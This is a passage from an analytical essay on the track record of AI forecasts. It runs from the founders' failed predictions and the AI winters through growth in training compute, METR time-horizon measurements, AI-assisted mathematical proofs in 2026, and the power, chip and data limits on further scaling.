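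| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics credit with "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Hard to judge |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Failed, though such models became influential |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965 | Within twenty years machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Failed |
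| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | 1990s | Failed |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | "In from three to eight years", a machine with average human general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed, but Minsky denied having said it |

### How much the founders really promised

Turing predicted a program that could fool three questioners in ten during a short typed conversation. That requires much less than a general system, and chatbots can now do it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* overstates his prediction as a forecast of answers indistinguishable from a person's. Overstating old forecasts in this way makes them look worse than they were.

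The Dartmouth organisers proposed a two-month study by ten men and did not promise a thinking machine. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the proposal wildly inaccurate, which seems harsh given how little its wording commits anyone to. But John McCarthy, its lead author, admitted fifty years later that the workshop had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought". Armstrong and colleagues also think that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly trained people could do. Understanding a sentence, which any child can do, presumably looked easier, and people did not yet have much reason to suspect it was harder.

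Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Sullivan suggests the Robbins problem as an example, which had puzzled mathematicians for sixty years before a program solved it in 1996, though the program proved the result without discovering it. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, adding that some people never seem to learn.

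Simon's twenty-year forecast comes closest to predicting advanced AI. (Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, while others cite a 1965 book.) Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in driving earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and some other work. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, because it depends on which jobs are worth giving to machines. Simon also wrote in 1960 that it would take "much less than 25 years" to gain the technical ability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations", as quoted in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. It is hard to read that as anything but a failed forecast of something very like advanced AI.

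The *Life* quotation is much less reliable. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared and later said that the reporter, Brad Darrach, had made the line up. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as capable of exploring the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled that he had actually agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

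Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was real, that it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate it in retrospect. Many contemporaries were unconvinced. In a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, listened to McCarthy and Minsky and then asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser guesses that after a week or so of serious study in the 1960s, his views would have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's than to Simon's and Minsky's.

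A 1972 survey also suggests that the famous optimists were not typical. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that.

### Why the early programs stalled

Most early programs worked by search. To plan a task, a program would list every action it could take, then every action that could follow each of those, and look through the resulting sequences for one that reached the goal. With ten possible actions at each step, it would have to check up to 100,000 sequences to find a five-step plan, and up to 100 billion billion to find a twenty-step plan. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Faster machines barely help, because a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

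The Dartmouth organisers already knew that trying every possible answer was inefficient. Researchers hoped that rules of thumb would let programs skip the unpromising ones, and this worked on small puzzles. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) reports that people then commonly assumed bigger problems needed only faster hardware and more memory. In the 1970s researchers applied new mathematical tools to the standard problems of AI and found that many were NP-complete or harder. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every case without the running time becoming impractically long as the problem grows.

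One way to avoid the combinatorial explosion was to limit a program to a small, simple world. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, finished in 1971, could discuss a table of toy blocks in English, follow commands and answer questions about what it had done. It amazed people, but Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable even with blocks, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

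Neural networks had their own setback. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer cannot compute some very simple functions, such as "one or the other, but not both". Networks with more layers can, but funding for the whole approach largely stopped anyway. By 1983 a leading textbook dismissed it in two sentences. For much of AI's seventy years, most of the field ignored what is now its leading method.

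The standard account of the first "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest, centres on a 1973 report by the applied mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill supported industrial automation and the study of the brain but opposed funding an ambitious science of machine intelligence that would join the two. According to this account, British funding then collapsed and American funders became wary.

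An article in Communications of the ACM disputes much of this account. The council wanted a reason to stop funding one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. The American cuts had a separate cause, a law barring the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. Meanwhile, the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The slump was probably real for a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs, but not for the field as a whole.

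### Expert systems and the second winter

In the 1980s researchers tried giving programs more knowledge instead of better search. An expert system is a list of if-then rules that engineers write after interviewing a specialist, plus a program that applies them. The computer manufacturer DEC used the best-known example, XCON, to turn customers' orders into complete configurations. XCON started with 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

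Expert systems were brittle because they relied entirely on their rules. An unusual case can make such a system fail, and every change in the business requires more rules. Firms that had bought the software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. Doug Lenat tried to fix the narrowness by having people type in general knowledge of the world, which he thought would take about 2,000 person-years. His system, Cyc, now has 30 million rules but still cannot learn the rest by reading.

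In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language, and committed over $1.3 billion to intelligent systems. The United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. The Pentagon's research agency abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and ten years after Japan's announcement nobody had computers like those it had planned.

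At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, autonomous vehicles failed, Japan gave up on its computing project, the start-ups collapsed and funding for AI disappeared. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years.

People tend to overstate the link between the second winter and forecasts of general AI. The boom before it was mostly about selling narrow products, and Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all of them extrapolations of computer power. The boom's collapse shows that investors overrated expert systems and that money can leave AI for a long time. The slump also lends some support to Gates's view that the work would survive a bust, since people kept developing neural networks under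 names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Famous quotations are a poor sample of forecasts, because people repeat the embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a broader collection of 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if forecasters gave a range and the year by which they gave it a 50% chance if they gave probabilities.

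Predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years, but the waiting times clustered. Of the 62 forecasts labelled as coming from experts, 21 predicted AI within 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as coming from non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that experts added nothing and that recent forecasts might well share the faults of the old ones. They found no support for the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

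AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala thought a spreadsheet column recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the forecast relied on expert authority. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). When Armstrong sorted the forecasts by occupation, they still bunched 10 to 25 years ahead, but much more strongly among people working specifically on AGI; 54% of their forecasts fell in that range, against 27% of those from other AI researchers.

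The collection is also biased towards early dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 forecasts. It puts their dates roughly a decade earlier than those from surveys of similar people. MIRI, the institute behind the original collection, has acknowledged that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to announce it. Muehlhauser adds that 18 of the 65 forecasts came from one close-knit group of futurists and 23 from a single series of interviews.

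Even the similarity between failed forecasts and the rest is weaker evidence against AI forecasts than it seems. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2012, all the forecasts from 1980 would have failed, along with the ten- and twenty-year forecasts from 1990 and the ten-year forecasts from 2000. Ten-year forecasts would make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts, so failed forecasts should look shorter than the full set. If they don't, people's forecasts must have changed over time, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Armstrong and Sotala concluded the opposite. When compared directly, forecasts from before and after 2000 look much alike, but all six from before 1980 were unusually short.

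It can be reasonable to keep predicting that advanced AI is twenty years away. AI Impacts points out that, under some reasonable starting beliefs, the predicted wait stays the same as time passes. Under Davidson's formula, the wait should grow with each year that passes without advanced AI. With his preferred 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, the date by which advanced AI is as likely as not to have arrived was 299 years away in 1956 and is 369 years away now.

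### From failed twenty-year forecasts to a fifty-year one

Advanced AI does not yet exist, so every forecast that it would arrive by a date now past has failed. The list of failures would be the same today whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or in 2300.

The failures do count against anyone who was confident all along. A forecaster who had said every year since 1956 that there was an even chance of advanced AI within twenty years would have been implying a chance of about 3.4% a year. At that rate, seventy years of failure were only 9% likely, compared with 81% under Davidson's 1 in 300. Someone who gave the two views equal weight in 1956 should now favour Davidson's by about 9 to 1 and put the chance of advanced AI in the next fifty years at 19%.

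But that calculation uses only the fact that advanced AI has not arrived, which the elapsed-time formula already includes. The failure of Simon's prediction in 1985 is part of that fact. Lowering the estimate once for seventy years without success and again because the pioneers were wrong counts most of the evidence twice.

The failed predictions are also evidence about how reliable forecasters are. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he gave largely the right reasons. Judging by credentials, the Dartmouth group should have been far more reliable. It is sensible to give less weight to anyone's confidence and to spread the probability over a wider range of dates, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend. A wider range includes early dates as well as late ones. Experts have sometimes been too pessimistic,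 too. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, their 2016 forecasts of particular milestones were too late as often as they were too early.

Forecasts of narrower goals are better evidence of how hard the problem is, because some of them eventually came true and we can measure the error. Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected, and Turing's conversation test took about one and a half times as long as he expected. If someone today predicts advanced AI in fifteen years and is wrong by the same factor as Simon and Newell, it will take sixty years. A fifty-year window therefore allows for a large error, but not quite that large. Two cases are very little evidence, though, and long forecasts have failed too. In the 1972 survey, 59% of respondents expected human-level machines within fifty years, and that deadline passed in 2022.

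Many early researchers were also wrong about what success at chess would bring. Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else, whereas they had expected any program that played so well to contain the core of human intelligence.

Whether the old failures apply to deep learning depends on whether what is still missing is grind or insight. Armstrong and colleagues define grind as steady work whose pace is fairly predictable, and contrast it with insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers. Armstrong and Sotala point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a problem like that. The founders of AI thought they had the main insights and that the remaining work was mostly grind. In 1961 Minsky even thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more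 memory could match people in fairly broad areas. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

People who expect advanced AI to come from larger versions of present systems are making the same kind of bet. Search programs gained only a few extra steps from each thousandfold increase in speed. The bet would look much stronger now if deep learning has gained more than that from increases in computing power.

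## What has grown since 2012

Deep learning has gained far more from extra computing power than the early search programs did. Accounts of these gains usually begin with AlexNet's win in a 2012 photograph-labelling contest.

### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs labeled by what they show. For the yearly contest, entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, some as specific as individual breeds of dog. Each program then made five guesses about every photograph in a new set, and it counted as an error only if all five were wrong. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet won with 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%, so the older methods had not improved in a year.

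The older programs looked for features that people had designed, such as edges at particular angles, and learned only how to classify the results. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, learned the features too. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning they slid small grids of weights across the image and recorded where each grid's pattern appeared. The first layer learned to pick out edges and patches of colour, and later layers combined these into more complicated shapes. Three more layers turned the shapes into a score for each category.

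The network had about 60 million weights, enough to memorise many of its training photographs instead of learning from them. To prevent this, the team added shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and randomly switched off half the units in some layers during training. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, but a single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would also have won easily.

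All this took a great deal of arithmetic, mostly multiplications that can be done in parallel, which graphics processors excel at. AlexNet didn't fit in the memory of one such chip, so Krizhevsky split it across two and trained it for five or six days. His team suggested in their paper that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve the results.

### Training compute and money

Researchers can estimate training compute from a model's hardware or from its design. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days on two chips, each capable of about 1.6 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at perhaps a third of full speed, the total was about 5 × 10^17 operations. For language models, the usual rule is six operations per weight for each word-piece of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion word-pieces, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

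Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates of training compute for 123 notable systems and fitted trend lines. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. After that it doubled roughly every six months. Over ten years, the earlier pace multiplies compute by 64 and the later pace by about a million.

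The more recent figures below come mostly from *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The efficiency figure is a personal best guess by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, from a February newsletter.

| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | Trend since 2020 among the five largest models at any time |
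| Cost of training | 3.5 times | Trend in the cost of training runs |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | What the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought since 2023, after inflation |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5 times | Quarterly sales since 2024 |
| Efficiency from better algorithms and data | About 10 times, but anywhere from 2 to 50 | Judgement based on published estimates |

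Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to six a year (90% interval). As of July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, from summer 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. There may well have been larger runs, because companies now publish so little about their training. Grok 4 used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet. That is thirty doublings in thirteen years, which would have taken fifty years at the pace before 2010.

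Most of this growth came from spending. If a company spends 3.5 times as much each year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation as the year before, its compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the measured figure. The two rates cover different periods, so the match is partly luck. But with chip improvement alone, training compute would have doubled about every 20 months, as it did before 2010.

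### Better algorithms and better data

An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same ability with less training compute. To measure progress in efficiency, researchers can choose a test score, find the models that reached it in different years, and see how quickly the compute required fell. They can also fit an equation that relates compute, date and ability across many models. Data for both methods is scarce because companies often keep their compute secret and models soon reach the top score on any test.

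*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares three similar estimates of how quickly algorithms have become more efficient. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improved about fourfold a year, and a study of open models found about threefold. All three estimates imply a halving time of roughly six to eight months.

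Despite this agreement, the rate is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reports that published estimates of how fast methods have improved range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own earlier work assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at the same time, and a critic argued that this could have inflated the estimated growth rate as much as ninefold. Ho still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, partly because of one direct comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

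Ho suspects that much of this improvement came from data rather than inventions. GPT-3 learned mostly from text that people had written for other purposes. Developers now filter such text heavily, pay specialists to write examples, and use strong models to produce training material for weaker ones. An early case was DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and needed about 3% of the training compute.

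Some of the inventions also yield most of their benefit only at large scale. The Transformer, a 2017 network design that lets a model compare every word in a passage with every other, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In one set of experiments that Ho discusses, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. That is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped about five powers of ten short. If it is even roughly right, a few old inventions account for much of the measured progress, and their gains grew because people kept spending more on compute.

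### Effective compute over ten years

Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which equals the compute needed to get the same result with the old methods.

In the decade after AlexNet, training compute would have grown by a factor of about one million if it doubled every six months (twenty doublings), and efficiency by about 33,000 if it doubled every eight months (fifteen doublings). Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 34 billion. A language model from the end of the decade would therefore match one built with 2012 methods and 34 billion times the compute used in 2012.

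The 34 billion figure depends heavily on the efficiency rate. Training compute growing five times a year multiplies by about ten million over a decade. Adding an efficiency gain of two times a year raises that to ten billion, while a gain of ten times a year raises it to about 10^17. Both rates lie inside Ho's 80% interval. Multiplying the two kinds of growth also assumes they are independent. If a Transformer's advantage increases with scale, some of the efficiency gain would not have occurred without the growth in compute. The 34 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it may be off by more than that.

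### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024 companies have found two more ways to make models more capable by using more computation. One is reinforcement learning. A model that has already learned to predict text attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The other is to let the model write out its reasoning at length before it answers, which uses more computation on each question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known model to combine the two, and people call such systems reasoning models.

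To compare models over time, Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the reasoning model o1 appeared, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's findings, describes reasoning as an improvement as big as the Transformer on at least some tests. It also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on reinforcement learning and similar late-stage training for a smaller model. The size of training runs alone is therefore an incomplete measure of progress.

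The speed-up isn't equally strong across all tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no clear speed-up on a fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models had to solve without outside tools, though there was too little early data to be sure.

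AI may now also be speeding up its own development. The most detailed study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

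### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed a measure that is easier to picture than an index score, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays experienced programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries every task six times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results:

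chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half on average, but it varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

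| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled fourteen times since GPT-3, or about once every five and a half months. The pace has increased. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a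 Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update includes the result for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The early search programs gained only about three steps from a machine a thousand times faster. Training compute, growing fivefold a year, takes 4.3 years to grow a thousandfold, and in that time a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 250 times. Better algorithms and data account for part of that growth, so the comparison is rough, but the difference between adding three steps and multiplying by 250 is too large for that to matter much.

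The exact time horizons are less reliable than the trend. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because few of the tasks were still too hard for the model. METR warned that its older set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The update added longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too.

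*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how much errors in the human task times affect the results. Plausible errors could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

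Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the start of this easy stretch in 2023, so some of the fast growth that followed was probably an artefact of the scale. But o3 was already past the easy stretch, so this can't explain the growth since then. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four months.

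The horizon is also much shorter at higher success rates. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success, an estimate it later lowered, and at about an hour for 80% success. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own real work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

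### The proofs of 2026

The most striking evidence of what the inputs produced comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with known answers. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the test's hardest level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By then AI was also proving theorems that no person had proved.

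On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start, and the solution proves that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to a hundred years of work by a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, arguing that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work. In November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that needs no outside force, also with a lot of help from AI.

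*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which means that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, guiding the approach at first, but recalled that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

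The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check against a short list of logical rules. People still have to confirm that the opening statement correctly states the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to trust the author or the AI for anything after it. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and a version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November.

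Some results went against expectations. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof about how fast a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers. For tables with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows as n^2.25, where many researchers had expected n^2.

In the older argument about forecasts, Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight rather than routine work. Either the hypothesis needed less insight than people thought, or more computation can help produce insight. Both possibilities weaken the claim that getting from present systems to advanced AI requires a rare human idea. They don't refute it, because mathematics suits reinforcement learning better than almost any other work: a program like Lean can check every attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon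 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that need judgement, which no such program can check.

### Was 2012 a real break?

Many histories treat AlexNet as the start of a new age. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names its periods after geological eras, with a "Paleozoic" of hand-written rules until 1986, then a "Mesozoic" of statistical methods until AlexNet. It marks further breaks at GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1.

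In their August 2026 essay *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues object to the usual story of "a long preamble followed by a revolution". They organise the history around changing ideas of what intelligence is, and argue that as systems learn more, the human contribution moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. The curated data and paid specialists behind recent models seem to fit this. They also ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that test scores can't answer this.

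The history of the ideas suggests that progress since 2012 owes more to bigger budgets than to new ideas. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of artificial neurons in 1943, before the Dartmouth workshop. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970, some fifteen years before it caught on. By 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues had built a convolutional network that read handwritten postcodes. In 2011, a Swiss group won several image contests with networks trained on graphics chips. AlexNet combined these pieces with a much larger set of photographs, and somebody else would probably have done so within a year or two. The growth in training compute had also sped up by about 2010, before AlexNet won its contest in 2012.

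Still, a large enough increase in budget can have effects that look like those of a new kind of method. Small neural networks had lost to rival methods for years, but larger ones beat those rivals by ten percentage points. Most of the field then switched to neural networks, and companies started paying for far larger ones. It is fair to date this change in the leading method and its funding to 2012, although neural networks were invented earlier.

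For the argument from history, growth in training compute matters more than the number of years that have passed. If compute doubled every 20 months from 1956 to 2010, it doubled about 32 times in that period. It has doubled about 30 times since AlexNet in 2012. People who make the argument stress that deep learning has led the field for only fourteen years, as though it had barely been tried. But measured by doublings of compute, the input that did most to drive progress, those years amount to nearly half of the field's history, and repeating them would take another billionfold increase.

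## Whether that growth can continue

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase another billionfold in about thirteen years. One of Gates's interviewees, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that anyone could tell from the record so far whether such growth would last. The neuroscientist said twice in *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* that any curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at the start.

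### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and m is the moment when y reaches half of L. Long before m, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is very nearly

y(t) ≈ (L × e^(−km)) × e^(kt)

This is exponential growth. The ceiling L and the midpoint m appear only in the single constant at the front, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can give the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early midpoint.

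Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of a million. After five years they stand at 31 and 32, and after seven years at 114 and 128. The difference is obvious only after ten years, when they stand at 506 and 1,023 and the first has already reached half its ceiling. Detecting the slowdown at 3% of the ceiling would require measurements accurate to within about 3%, and measurements of AI, such as METR's time horizons, are far less accurate than that.

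So the neuroscientist was right that exponential growth is not evidence of a high ceiling, though it isn't evidence of a low one either. Changes in the growth rate do give some information about the ceiling, because a logistic curve's growth rate falls from the start, in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before, which doesn't fit a single logistic curve. It could fit several curves stacked on top of one another, and reasoning models may be on the steep part of a new one. In 2022 the neuroscientist guessed that deep learning might be stuck in about ten years, and it is too early to tell whether that was right.

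### Fifty more years at this pace

Growth in training compute must slow at some point in the next fifty years, even if nobody can predict when. At fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, compute would grow by a factor of 4^50, or about 10^30, in fifty years. Today's chips perform very roughly a trillion operations per joule of energy. At that efficiency, a training run 10^30 times as large as Grok 4's would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 40 billion years. Even with chips a million times as efficient, it would use 40,000 years of the Sun's output.

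The third premise of the argument, that the inputs will keep growing, is therefore false if it means growing at the present rate until 2076. The conclusion can still hold if advanced AI arrives before that growth slows, or if slower growth over the remaining decades is enough to produce it.

### Power, chips, data and money

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be possible by 2030 under each of four limits:

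| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Supply of chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI thought a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations in the summer of 2025. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from there, it will reach Epoch AI's figure in the spring of 2029 and pass the top of the range that power would allow in the autumn of 2030.

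Power is a problem partly because training is easiest with all the chips in one place, since they constantly exchange updates to the weights. Epoch AI expected a single site to get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of one to five large nuclear reactors. Companies can link several sites, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

The total computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used for the largest training runs grows fivefold, so the share of the world's new chips that one run needs doubles every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years.

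Data is the least certain limit. Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. But images and video add a lot more data, models can write training material for other models, and reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs text. Such problems are easy to produce in mathematics and programming but much harder to produce for work like running a charity.

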